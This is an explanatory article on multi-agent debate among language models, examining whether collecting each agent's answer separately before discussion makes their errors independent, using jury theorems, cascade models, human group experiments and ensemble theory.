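# Independent first rounds in AI debate and the problem of correlated judgements

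## What an independent first round is and what it is for

An independent first round is the opening stage of a discussion between AI systems, in which each system answers the question before seeing any other answer. Papers often call it round 0. Designers include it to record each system's own answer before the others can influence it.

In this example, three agents, A, B and C, receive a yes-or-no question. If a shop raises a price by 20% and then cuts the new price by 20%, is the final price the same as the original? The correct answer is no, because a price of 100 rises to 120 and then falls to 96. An agent is one instance of a language model that answers and takes part in the exchange, and all three may be copies of one model. Together they form a panel, the group whose answers the protocol combines.

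In a simultaneous protocol, all agents answer in parallel within a round and see only earlier rounds. The discussion then runs as follows:

1. **Separate answers.** Each agent receives the question and no other agent's answer. A does the arithmetic and answers no. B lets the two percentages cancel and answers yes. C answers no.
2. **Exchange.** The program that runs the discussion copies each answer, with its reasoning, to the other two agents.
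3. **Revision.** Each agent answers again with all three earlier answers in its prompt. B's new answer takes over the figure of 96 from A's working and changes to no. Exchange and revision can repeat for several rounds.
4. **Vote.** The program counts the last answers and returns the one that more than half of the agents gave. This is a majority vote, and here the result is no, by three to nil.

In a sequential protocol, the same agents answer one after another. Suppose B goes first and answers yes. C receives the question with B's answer and reasoning, and also answers yes. A then receives both responses. It may still answer no, but its prompt contains two contrary answers and it is already outvoted. Only B answered without seeing another agent's answer. A later section covers experiments on speaking order, which test how often agents in A's position give way.

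In multi-agent debate, agents read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. If a program instead counts the votes as soon as the agents have answered separately, the panel is an ensemble, which is a group of predictors whose outputs are combined by vote or average without discussion.

*Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026) puts the difference between the opening round and the later ones into two equations. Write q for the question, xᵢᵗ for agent i's response in round t, and X₋ᵢᵗ for the responses of all the other agents in that round:

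xᵢ¹ = Sᵢ(q)

xᵢᵗ⁺¹ = Uᵢ(q, xᵢᵗ, X₋ᵢᵗ)

The function S produces the opening answer and U updates it. The first round is called "independent" only because the other agents' responses appear in the second equation and not in the first. Statistical independence is a stronger condition.

### Separate answers are not a universal default

Papers differ on whether debate normally starts with separate answers. *Beyond Answer Sharing* presents them as part of the standard protocol. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, describe sequential debate as "a common implementation" and use it themselves. Their three agents speak in a fixed order for four rounds, so only the first of the twelve messages comes from an agent that has not read any others.

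Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, surveyed 141 studies published between 2023 and 2025 and found no widely accepted definition of multi-agent debate. One early paper has the agents work towards a common final answer, another does not require consensus, and a third gives the decision to a judge. Motger and colleagues classed 47.0% of the 151 distinct debate designs in these studies as simultaneous, 42.4% as sequential and 8.0% as hybrids that alternate the two. A reader therefore cannot assume that the agents in a multi-agent debate first answered separately.

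The change from one protocol to the other can be very small. Motger and colleagues use ChatEval, a much-cited system in which agents evaluate texts, as an example. Its three debaters, Alice, Bob and Carol, run on the same model. In the one-by-one variant, Alice answers first, Bob answers with Alice's message in his chat history, and Carol answers with both messages in hers. In the simultaneous variant, the system broadcasts all three messages only after the round ends. Another variant adds a model that summarises each round. *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (2025) reuses these variants and describes simultaneous talk as a way to cancel the effect of speaking order.

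In a sequential protocol, later rounds do not restore the lost independence. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes a protocol in which each agent sees the current-round responses of agents who have already spoken and the previous-round responses of those who have not. After the first message, every agent therefore answers with another agent's text in its prompt.

A debate can hide the agents' first answers from one another and still have them take turns afterwards, because these are separate design choices. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents solve logic puzzles by working out the role of each player. Each agent first assigns a role to every player on its own and gives a confidence score for each assignment. The agents then take turns arguing about one player at a time. After hearing all the arguments about that player, each agent decides whether to change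 the role it assigned.

The opening prompt may also contain more than the question. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents answer independently in round 1 and then revise twice, but each agent's first prompt already includes text about the relations between the agents. The agents therefore have some information about one another before they exchange any answers.

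Model Council, a mode of the Researcher agent in Microsoft Copilot, is a current product that collects separate answers. According to Microsoft, it runs the same question through a GPT agent and a Claude agent at the same time, keeps both full reports, and adds a summary of where they agree, where they diverge and what each contributes. The procedure Microsoft describes has no revision step or vote, so it stops after the first round, before any debate. Users need to belong to Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme for experimental features.

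A separate first answer is informative only if the agent is free to choose it. In an oversight debate, two AI debaters argue opposite sides before a judge who is less able or less informed than they are. The prompt assigns the sides, so hiding each debater's opening statement from the other would not show what either would have answered if free to choose.

### What a vote gains when voters err independently

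The mathematical case for separate answers goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, who published his jury theorem in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern statement. A group chooses by majority between two options, one of which is correct. The theorem needs two assumptions:

- **Competence.** Each voter has the same probability p of being right, and p is greater than one half.
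- **Independence.** Whether one voter is right carries no information about whether any other voter is right.

If both hold, the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows (through odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1. The votes behave like tosses of a coin weighted towards the correct answer. With more tosses, it is less likely that most land on the wrong side.

Suppose three independent voters are each right 70% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is right in either case, so its accuracy is 78.4%. The same calculation gives 83.7% for five voters and 92.2% for eleven. Each voter is still right only 70% of the time, so the gain comes entirely from the voters making their mistakes on different questions.

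The theorem's conclusion reverses when each voter is right less than half the time. Three independent voters who are each right 30% of the time produce a correct majority only 21.6% of the time, and adding voters lowers that percentage further.

Majority votes are common in multi-agent debate. Motger and colleagues found them in 46.4% of the 97 designs that specified how the panel reaches its result. Many of the test questions have more than two options but only one right answer, so wrong votes can be split among several answers. The earlier percentages apply only to questions with two options.

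### Communication and common cause

The independence assumption can fail in two ways. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, separate causal dependence, where opinions affect one another, from probabilistic dependence, where opinions are correlated. An independent first round helps with causal dependence. Influence produces correlation, but people who have never had any contact can also hold correlated opinions.

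Communication is the more visible source. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that if most members of a group follow the same opinion leader, the majority is no wiser than the leader. In the shop example, suppose B speaks first, and A and C copy B's answer. If B is right on 70% of such questions, the vote of all three is also right on 70% of them, and the group loses the 8.4 percentage points that independent voting would have added by Condorcet's arithmetic.

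A common cause is something that affects all the agents before they communicate. Dietrich and Spiekermann use the weather as an example. Suppose jurors see more good in a defendant when the sun shines. On a sunny day their verdicts lean towards innocence together, even if no juror knows what another thinks. The price question can have a similar effect on a panel of language models. Its two equal percentages look as if they cancel, and if A, B and C are copies of a model that tends to cancel them, all three may answer yes without communicating. The result is wrong unanimity, in which every agent gives the same incorrect answer.

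Votes cast by secret ballot can still be correlated through this second source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it "a tempting mistake" to infer that votes are probabilistically independent just because they do not affect one another. The entry lists shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and shared conditions such as noise or heat as common causes, and explains why the correlation they produce is usually positive. One voter's error makes it more likely that the evidence was misleading, which makes errors by the others more likely.

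Many things could cause the language models on a panel to give correlated answers. In 81.5% of the designs that Motger and colleagues surveyed, the agents within a debate run on the same base model, so they share the effects of its training. The prompt can also correlate their answers. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) has each model solve the problem alone in the initial round, but it also gives the models personas, one of which, a careful reader, is told to prefer simple textbook truths over tricky interpretations. Giving that instruction to the whole panel would bias every answer in the same direction before the models had exchanged any messages.

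A calculation with invented numbers shows how much harm this can do. Suppose five in six questions are plain and the rest are misleading, and each agent is right on 80% of the plain questions but only 20% of the misleading ones. Each agent's overall accuracy is still 70%. Suppose also that the agents never communicate, and that they err independently of one another on any given question.

| Voters | Majority right if errors are fully independent | Majority right if one question in six is misleading |
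|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.4% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 79.5% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 82.6% |
| Very many | approaches 100% | approaches 83.3% |

With three voters the loss is easy to miss. With eleven it is nearly ten percentage points, and beyond that extra agents hardly help: a large panel is right on almost every plain question and wrong on almost every misleading one. (A later section expresses losses of this kind as an effective number of voters, the number of independent voters whose average would vary as much as that of the actual panel.)

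Hiding the first answers removes communication as a source of correlated errors in those answers, but no other source. Under the Common Cause Principle, which Dietrich and Spiekermann take from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, things that do not affect one another are independent once their common causes are held fixed. Hiding the answers does not hold those causes fixed, because the agents still have the same training, prompt and misleading question. It does make the remaining correlation easier to interpret, since any tendency of the hidden answers to be wrong together must come from something the agents shared beforehand.

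The protection also ends with the first round, because each later answer depends on the other agents' earlier ones. Condorcet's figures therefore no longer apply to a vote taken at the end of the exchange. Agents can't correct each other without this dependence. B could adopt A's correct working only because the protocol showed it to B.

### What the round leaves behind

Separate first answers also show how far the panel disagreed before its members could persuade each other, and some protocols use this to decide whether to continue. In the synchronous version of *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), models give separate verdicts on a moral dilemma and go on to a second round only if the verdicts differ. They stop when they agree or after four rounds. This rule saves computation on easy cases, but if all the models make the same error, they agree at once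 and never discuss it.

The first answers also provide a baseline vote. In the shop example, the panel was two to one for no before discussion and three to nil afterwards. The majority was already correct, so the discussion changed B's answer but not the panel's. Someone who saw only the final count might credit the debate with a result that a simple vote had already produced.

Finally, the record shows which agents changed position. Xu and colleagues could not get this information from their sequential debates, where every answer after the first may already reflect an earlier one. Their panels combined one stronger model with two copies of a weaker one, and they wanted to know which model's answer prevailed when the two disagreed. They therefore also put every question to each model separately. On about 45% of the questions, the separate answers differed and the debate ended on one of them.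 For these questions, they counted how often each model's answer won.

All the models ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, so a model's standalone answer was a reasonable guide to what it would have said in the debate without the others. At higher temperatures, a separately collected answer may differ from the debate answer by chance. An independent first round avoids this problem because it records the answer that the agent then revises.

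Even then, the cause of a changed answer is unclear. B may have switched to "no" because A's working contained the figure 96, or because the second prompt led it to redo the sum. To tell these apart, experimenters need a reflection control, in which agents revise for as many rounds as in the debate but never see one another's answers.

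## The view that answers must be collected before anyone speaks

An agent that has heard other answers may answer better than it would have alone but give the panel less information. If it goes along with the others, its own evidence never enters the record, and agents that answer later cannot use it. People who take this view conclude that a protocol should collect every answer before allowing discussion.

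Economists worked out the theory in 1992, in two papers about people who face the same choice one after another. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines an informational cascade as a situation in which a person does best to copy the previous choice, whatever their own information suggests. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) independently reached a similar result. People in these models copy others because they are trying to be right, not because they enjoy conforming or fear standing out.

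Banerjee's introductory example has 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants. Before anyone arrives, the odds are 51 to 49 that restaurant A is better. Each person also has an equally reliable private tip. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A arrives first and goes to A. The second person can infer the first person's tip from that choice. That tip cancels out her own, which favours B, so she goes by the prior odds and also picks A. The third person learns nothing from her choice, because she would have picked A with either tip, so he is in the same position she was, as is everyone after him. All 100 people eat at A, although their combined information makes it almost certain that B is better.

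### A cascade step by step

The same thing can happen in a panel that answers in sequence. Suppose the answer to a question is yes or no, with equal odds at the start. Each agent has a private signal, or evidence of its own, that is right 70% of the time. Given the correct answer, the signals are independent. Each agent sees all earlier answers but not the signals behind them, and follows its own signal when the evidence is tied.

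1. **The first agent** follows its signal. Suppose it answers yes.
2. **The second agent** also answers yes if its signal is yes. If its signal is no, the evidence is tied and it answers no. Either way, its answer reveals its signal.
3. **The third agent** now sees two yeses. Even if its own signal is no, the odds in favour of yes are 7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7 = 7/3, which is a probability of 70%. It therefore answers yes whatever its signal. (Had the first two agents disagreed, their answers would have cancelled out, and the third agent would have been in the first agent's position.)
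4. **The fourth agent** knows that the third would have answered yes in any case. It has the same two informative answers to go on, plus its own signal, so it also answers yes. So does every agent after it.

The first two agents are both right with probability 0.7² = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3² = 0.09. They disagree in the remaining 42% of cases, and the process starts again with the next two. A cascade is practically certain in a long enough sequence, and it settles on the correct answer with probability 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or 84.5%.

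| Agents | Majority right if they answer separately | Majority right if they answer in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 81.9% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| Very many | approaches 100% | approaches 84.5% |

With three agents, answering in sequence does not change the majority's answer, because the third signal is lost only when the first two agents agree and so already form a majority. With five agents, the sequential figure is 0.49 + 0.42 × 0.49 + 0.42² × 0.7 = 0.819, slightly below the figure for separate answers. The gap widens as more agents are added, because each agent who answers separately adds new evidence, while a sequential panel soon stops gaining any.

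The exact limit depends on what agents do when the evidence is tied. Banerjee assumes that they follow their own signal, because this keeps herding to a minimum. Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that they toss a coin. The second answer is then a less reliable guide to the second agent's signal, and their formula gives a limit of 75.3% when signals are right 70% of the time.

No agent in the sequence has a reason to behave differently. The third agent is right 78.4% of the time, compared with 70% if it ignored the others, and agents far down the line are right almost 84.5% of the time. But an agent that copies withholds information that would have helped everyone after it, which Banerjee calls a "herd externality". Telling agents to be as accurate as possible would not remove the problem, because copying makes each of them more accurate.

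### What agreement is worth

The three-agent majority in the table is equally accurate under both protocols, but unanimous answers are less reliable when the agents answer in sequence. Three agents answering separately all agree on 37% of questions and are right on 92.7% of those. Three agents answering in sequence all agree on 58% of questions and are right on only 84.5% of those. The third agent in the sequence agrees whenever the first two do, which makes unanimity more common and less informative.

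The difference grows with panel size. A unanimous answer from eleven agents is right more than 99.9% of the time if they answer separately. If they answer in sequence, the figure stays at 84.5%, because the last nine agents only repeat what the first two said.

The order of speakers also matters when some are better informed. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if the best-informed person chooses first, everyone else immediately follows. A panel might have one agent whose signal is right 80% of the time and two whose signals are right 70% of the time. If the strong agent goes first, the others copy it and the panel is right 80% of the time. If all three answer separately, the majority is right 82.6% of the time. Answering in sequence also gives 82.6% if the strong agent goes last, because the other two have already revealed their signals. Bikhchandani and colleagues therefore suggest that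 it may be better for the least informed to decide first, though they doubt that this order would arise by itself.

### Why the loss is hard to undo

Once a cascade has begun, the missing evidence can't be recovered from the answers. If an agent would say yes whichever signal it received, its answer doesn't show which one it had. Adding more agents doesn't help, because they copy the earlier answers too.

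Both papers therefore consider hiding the early choices. Banerjee describes this as destroying information, and shows that it can benefit a large enough population if the first n people choose without seeing one another and everyone after them sees all earlier choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest the same. With the signals in the worked example, a vote of eleven agents who choose separately is right 92.2% of the time, and every later agent can use the result.

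New evidence can still correct a mistaken cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated what happens over 1,000 choices when signals are right 75% of the time and a further signal occasionally becomes public. With no public signals, the sequence ends in the correct cascade with probability 0.81. An average of one public signal raises this to 0.86, and an average of ten raises it to 0.98. A cascade breaks easily because it rests on information from only the first few people, even if many more have joined since. In a panel of language models, a calculator result that every agent can see could have the same effect. This approach needs a source of new evidence, whereas collecting first answers separately uses evidence the agents already have.

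### Can a listener discount copied answers?

One objection is that a rational listener can allow for copying. If the fourth agent knows that the third was bound to agree, it can ignore the third answer. The agents in the worked example already do this. It stops them from counting eleven yeses as eleven pieces of evidence, but it does not give them access to the nine signals that had no effect on any answer.

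Discounting also requires knowing which answers each agent had seen before giving its own. Suppose a user learns only that all eleven agents answered yes. The chance that they are right is over 99.9% if they answered separately and 84.5% if they answered in sequence, and the user cannot tell which figure applies without knowing the protocol.

A reader of a transcript may not be able to tell whether an agent that agrees with the others has copied them or worked the problem out afresh, as with B's changed answer in the shop example. An independent first round removes this particular doubt about the first answers, because the agents had nothing to copy.

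### Sharing reasons as well as answers

The cascade argument is strongest when people see only one another's choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare this with a version in which each person sees the earlier signals. The two versions run identically until a cascade begins. After that, when signals are visible, a signal still informs later people even if its owner doesn't follow it, so a long enough run of contrary signals changes later choices. In the worked example, an eleventh agent that could see all the signals would be right 92.2% of the time, as often as the majority of a separate panel.

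Banerjee likewise finds no loss from herding when a choice fully reveals the information behind it. His example is people who estimate a quantity and can adjust their estimate by any amount, so that a small difference in private information produces a small difference in the estimate. A yes-or-no answer is too coarse to show such small differences.

Agents in a debate often share their reasoning as well as their answers, as A did with B in the shop example, so the sequential column of the table is not a forecast for such debates. Suppose the third agent writes that its own calculation points to no, but that it will answer yes because the first two did. The fourth agent can use that calculation, and the cascade may end there.

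Sharing reasons works only if agents also report evidence against the answer they give. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that communication leads people to the correct choice if it is credible and costless. If an agent reads two arguments for yes and adds a third without mentioning its evidence for no, that evidence is lost, just as it would be in a bare vote. Collecting first answers separately does not require agents to report such evidence.

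### How human groups do it

Expert panels combined separate judgements with discussion long before anyone applied the idea to language models. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, describe the Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer proposed in 1963. Each member first gives a judgement alone. A moderator then shares the judgements and reasons with the group anonymously, and members may revise their own. The cycle repeats until they reach consensus.

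Besides hiding first answers, the Delphi method uses private questionnaires to keep members anonymous, which may reduce social pressure. A moderator controls what they see between rounds and usually summarises their estimates with a mean or median. According to Gürçay and colleagues, a 1999 review by Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies and tied with them in two. The review's findings also favoured Delphi over groups whose members never exchanged views. These results support making separate first judgements and then exchanging views, but they don't isolate the effect of either step.

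The nominal group technique, which André Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven developed around 1970, brings the members into one room. They write down their ideas in silence and then read them out one at a time while someone lists them. After discussing the list to clarify it, they rank or vote on the ideas in private. Everyone therefore records their ideas before anyone speaks, but the members lose the anonymity they would have in Delphi.

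In estimate-talk-estimate, members write separate estimates, explain them to one another and then write new ones. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein recommend it as an easier version of Delphi in *Noise*, their 2021 book on unwanted variation in human judgement. Their general rule is to obtain independent judgements from several people before considering whether to combine them. A multi-agent debate with an independent first round follows much the same order as estimate-talk-estimate.

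### What the experiments tested

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment on how people's estimates change once they see those of others. In twelve sessions of twelve people, 144 students in Zurich answered six factual questions, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy or the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. Each student answered every question five times in a row. Students earned money for estimates close to the truth and nothing for agreeing with others.

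The students always made their first estimate separately. For two of the questions, they then learned nothing about the others' estimates. For another two they saw the group's average after each round, and for the last two they saw every individual estimate. Both kinds of feedback sharply reduced the spread of estimates, but the error of the group's combined estimate fell only slightly, and not significantly.

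Lorenz and colleagues interpret this with an identity for squared errors:

error of the group's average = average error of its members − diversity

Diversity here is the variance of the estimates. Suppose the truth is 100 and two people guess 80 and 140. Their average is 110, which has a squared error of 100. The average of their individual squared errors is 1,000, and the diversity is 900. If the two then move to 105 and 115, both estimates improve and the average of their squared errors drops to 125. But the diversity also drops, to 25, so the squared error of the group's average is still 100.

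The narrower spread can also mislead an outsider. Lorenz and colleagues found that the truth moved towards the edge of the range of estimates, making the range a worse guide to the truth, yet the students became more confident. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes a similar risk. After people see one another's estimates, the group can cluster more tightly around a value far from the truth.

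This experiment is weaker support for hidden first answers than its title suggests. Everyone first answered separately, so it did not compare hidden with visible first answers. The average shown to the students was also a poor summary, because a few enormous guesses inflated it. For the murder question, the true figure was 198, but the ordinary average of all first estimates was 838, while the geometric mean, which gives extreme values less weight, was 174. Gürçay and colleagues suspected that numbers alone were too little feedback, and in their experiment estimates improved after 90 seconds of written discussion. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed data from 2,885 people and found that the effect of influence depends partly on how the first estimates are distributed. An organiser can observe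 that distribution only by collecting the estimates before anyone sees another person's.

*Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* (Frey and van de Rijt, 2020) directly compares answers given with and without knowledge of earlier answers. According to *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (2020), a news item from the European University Institute, groups of 10 to 14 people answered 30 questions with two options each, such as which of two shapes was larger or when the French Revolution began. In one condition, participants answered in turn and could see how many earlier participants had chosen each option. In the other, they could not see these counts.

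The main analysis covers the 25 questions that people working alone were more likely to get right than wrong. Frey and van de Rijt's *Appendix to “Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd”* lists the results of eight sessions separately. In total, the majority was right in 179 of 200 cases when earlier votes were hidden and in 160 of 200 when they were visible. Hidden votes did better in seven sessions and tied in the eighth. Individual votes, however, were more accurate when people could see the earlier ones. The cascade model predicts that visible votes will make individual answers better and majorities worse.

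A second experiment, run online, included groups of 100. On easy questions, people in long sequences eventually corrected early mistakes, but on difficult ones they showed no tendency to correct a wrong majority. So real people recover from some bad starts that would trap the agents in the worked example, probably because not everyone follows the majority.

Frey and van de Rijt also cite earlier experiments in which groups did better when people first voted separately and then revised after seeing the other votes. Yang and Grenier, in *How Social Influence Shapes Collective Intelligence in Binary Choices*, try to explain why seeing the same kind of information helps in one protocol and harms in the other. In their model, a person answers correctly with probability

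(1 − w) × I + w × S(x)

where I is the chance of being right alone, w is the weight the person gives to others, and x is the share of the others who chose the correct answer. The function S exaggerates majorities, so that a share of 60% has the pull of 69%. Suppose someone would be right 60% of the time alone and gives equal weight to both terms. If only 30% of the answers they see are correct, their chance of being right falls to 38%.

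When people answer in sequence, one or two early mistakes are enough to produce such a low share, whereas many people have to be wrong if everyone answers at once. In Yang and Grenier's simulations of questions that people usually get right, visible answers made majorities worse in sequential groups. In simultaneous groups, moderate influence improved majorities, and only very strong influence made them worse. Yang and Grenier recommend that people write down their answers before sharing them, as in the Delphi method.

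Yang and Grenier set the strength of influence separately for different experiments, so their simulations are not independent confirmation. Their reanalysis of published data is more persuasive. In three sequential experiments, groups that could see earlier answers tended to end up either mostly right or mostly wrong, while answers given separately formed a single cluster. The one simultaneous experiment, which had only two rounds of revision, did not show this split.

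The advantage of hidden answers can reverse on questions that most people get wrong. When people answer these questions separately, the majority is usually wrong, whereas a few correct early votes can lead later voters to the right answer if votes are visible. Frey and van de Rijt had few such questions, so the evidence is limited. In the online groups of 100, the majority was right in 9% of cases when votes were hidden and in 30% when they were visible. The laboratory groups showed a similar but less certain difference, and the smaller online groups showed none.

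## The view that separate answers are still not independent

Hiding people's answers from each other does little to prevent group errors on questions that mislead most people. In Frey and van de Rijt's large online groups, the majority usually got such questions wrong even when votes were hidden, because most people made the same mistake separately.

People who hold the second view agree that agents should not copy one another, but they deny that hiding answers makes errors independent, because common causes such as shared training and misleading questions remain. In the extreme case, three copies of one model receive the same prompt at temperature 0. They meet every requirement of an independent first round, yet they nearly always give the same answer, so a vote among them is hardly more reliable than one copy's answer.

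### A panel that gains little from voting

Most panels fall between that extreme and Condorcet's independent voters. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions. It has a 90% chance of being right on each of 70 easy questions and a 23.3% chance on each of 30 hard ones, which tend to mislead it. On average it gets 63 easy questions and 7 hard ones right, so its overall accuracy is 70%. Each agent samples its own answer from this model, at a temperature high enough for answers to vary, without seeing any other agent's answer.

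Three voters with fully independent errors and the same accuracy would produce a correct majority 78.4% of the time. These three manage about 72%.

| Agents | Majority right on the 70 easy questions | Majority right on the 30 hard questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.0 | 7.0 | 70.0% |
| 3 | 68.0 | 4.1 | 72.2% |
| 5 | 69.4 | 2.6 | 72.0% |
| 11 | 70.0 | 0.7 | 70.7% |
| Very many | approaches 70 | approaches 0 | approaches 70% |

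Voting raises accuracy on easy questions and lowers it on hard ones. A panel of three answers about five more easy questions correctly than a single agent does, and about three fewer hard ones. Adding two more agents gains 1.4 easy questions and loses 1.5 hard ones, so a panel of five is slightly less accurate than a panel of three. An infinitely large panel would be no more accurate than a single agent.

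On any one question, the draws are independent. If the question is hard, the second agent has a 76.7% chance of being wrong whether or not the first one was. Across the whole set, however, the errors are correlated. An agent is wrong on 30% of all questions, but on 61% of the questions that another agent got wrong. The rate is higher because 23 of the first agent's 30 expected errors fall on hard questions, which the second agent is also likely to get wrong.

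### The variance of an average and the effective number of voters

A standard formula shows why extra agents soon stop helping. Suppose n agents each give a numerical judgement with variance σ², a measure of how widely it scatters around its mean, and every pair of judgements has the same correlation ρ. A correlation of 0 means that two judgements show no tendency to rise and fall together, and 1 means that they do so perfectly.

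The variance of the sum contains n variances, each equal to σ², and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides its variance by n²:

variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

The second term shrinks towards zero as the panel grows, but the first does not contain n, so adding agents cannot reduce it. If ρ is 0.25, even an infinitely large panel has a quarter of the variance of a single judgement.

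The effective number of voters restates this as a head count. An average of m independent judgements has variance σ²/m. Setting this equal to the variance above and solving for m gives

effective number of voters = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The effective number is n when ρ = 0 and 1 when ρ = 1. As n grows, it approaches 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.1, 100 agents count as about 9 independent ones, and no panel can count as more than 10.

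To apply the formula to the 100 questions, score a right answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0. The average score is then the share of agents who are right. An agent is wrong 30% of the time in general and 61.1% of the time when another agent is wrong. The correlation is the rise between those two figures as a fraction of the largest possible rise, which would take the second figure to 100%:

ρ = (61.1 − 30) / (100 − 30) ≈ 0.44

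Three agents therefore count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.44), or about 1.6 independent voters. An endless panel counts as 2.25.

### What the effective number leaves out

The effective number describes how much the share of correct votes varies from question to question. It does not determine how often the majority is right, which depends on how often that share is above one half. In the example, the effective number rises from 1.6 with three agents to 1.8 with five and 2.0 with eleven, while the majority's accuracy falls.

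Two panels can have the same individual accuracy and the same correlation, and so the same effective number at every size, yet differ widely in majority accuracy. A second panel might also have agents who are right 70% of the time, but who all give one shared answer on four ninths of the questions, chosen at random, and err independently on the rest. The correlation is again 0.44. With three agents, the majority is right 74.7% of the time, compared with 72.2% in the first panel. As the panel grows, its majority accuracy approaches 86.7%, compared with 70% in the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that correlations between pairs may not fully describe the dependence within a group.

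A constant bias shared by all the agents does not change the effective number of independent agents. Suppose each agent's estimate of a length is 10 metres too high on average and varies independently around that value. Then ρ is 0 and every agent counts in full, but as the panel grows, its average settles 10 metres above the true length.

The effective number also depends on the questions. On the 70 easy questions alone, the same agents have a correlation of 0, so three of them count as three independent agents. Quoting a panel's effective number without saying which questions produced it is therefore misleading.

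### Disagreement helps only if accuracy survives

Ensemble theory reaches the same limit from the other direction, by asking what disagreement is worth. Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, begin with the observation that a million identical networks hold no more information than one. They then derive, for neural networks, the identity that Lorenz and colleagues applied to crowds, in which the group's error is its members' average error minus their diversity. Krogh and Vedelsby give each member a weight and call the diversity "ambiguity". It cannot be negative, so the ensemble's squared error is never larger than the average squared error of its members. (This guarantee covers averages of numerical outputs. A majority vote can do worse than a typical voter, as it does on the 30 hard questions.)

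More disagreement can make a panel less accurate, because a change that raises the ambiguity can raise the average error by even more. Suppose the true value is 100 and two agents estimate 104 and 108. Their average squared error is 40 and the ambiguity is 4, which leaves an ensemble error of 36. If the second agent is replaced with one that estimates 140, the ambiguity rises to 324, but the average error rises to 808, so the ensemble error rises to 484.

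Krogh and Vedelsby saw this trade-off in an experiment. They trained five identical networks to approximate a square wave, using 200 examples. In one version they held back a different 40 examples from each network, so that the networks would learn different things and disagree more. But each network also had less to learn from, and the ensemble's error was no lower than when every network used all 200. In other set-ups, holding back examples raised or lowered the error, and they could not tell in advance when it would help.

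Ambiguity is practical to use because measuring it requires only the members' outputs, not the correct answers. High ambiguity guarantees a high average error, because members whose answers are far apart cannot all be close to the truth. But members that share a bias can agree closely and still be wrong, so low ambiguity does not guarantee a low error.

*Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) deals with votes instead of averages. A random forest is a large set of decision trees that vote on how to classify each case. Each tree trains on a different random sample of the data and considers only a few randomly chosen input variables at each split. As the number of trees grows, the forest's error rate approaches the share of cases on which a wrong class tends to get more votes than the right one. In the 100-question example, the 30 hard questions make up the corresponding share.

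Breiman also gives an upper limit on that error:

error ≤ ρ̄(1 − s²) / s²

Here ρ̄ is the average correlation between trees, and the strength s is the average margin by which trees favour the right class over the leading wrong one. With two classes, s equals twice the trees' accuracy minus 1. If trees are right 80% of the time and have a correlation of 0.10, then s is 0.6 and the error is at most 17.8%. If halving the correlation to 0.05 also lowers accuracy to 70%, s falls to 0.4 and the limit rises to 26.3%. Breiman therefore recommends adding randomness that lowers the correlation "while maintaining strength".

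He expected the bound to be loose, and it is useless for the 100-question panel because it only limits the error to at most 233%, while the true figure for an infinitely large panel is 30%. The bound helps identify what matters but can't be used to predict accuracy.

Random forests show that designers can create useful disagreement. On one data set of letters, Breiman's single trees were wrong 19.8% of the time and the forest 3.5% of the time. On a diabetes data set, the figures were 33.1% and 24.2%. His trees differed because he varied their training data and the variables they used. Three answers from one language model share the same training and differ only through random sampling of the output.

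Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derive an error floor for panels of language models. They assume that each model's error depends partly on a hidden difficulty factor common to all models and partly on noise of its own. If every model has accuracy α above one half and every pair has hidden correlation ρ, the error of an endless panel approaches

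Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With an accuracy of 70% and a hidden correlation of 0.5, the floor is about 23%. This ρ describes the hidden factors, not the right and wrong answers themselves, so it is not interchangeable with the 0.44 in the earlier example.

The floor applies to the best possible rule for combining the answers, not just to majority voting, but this result depends on the assumed pattern of difficulty. In the 100-question example, a program that knew both accuracy rates could collect very many answers, recognise a hard question from its split of roughly 77 to 23, and correctly return the minority's answer. In Turkmen and colleagues' model, difficulty varies smoothly and the majority answer is always more likely to be right.

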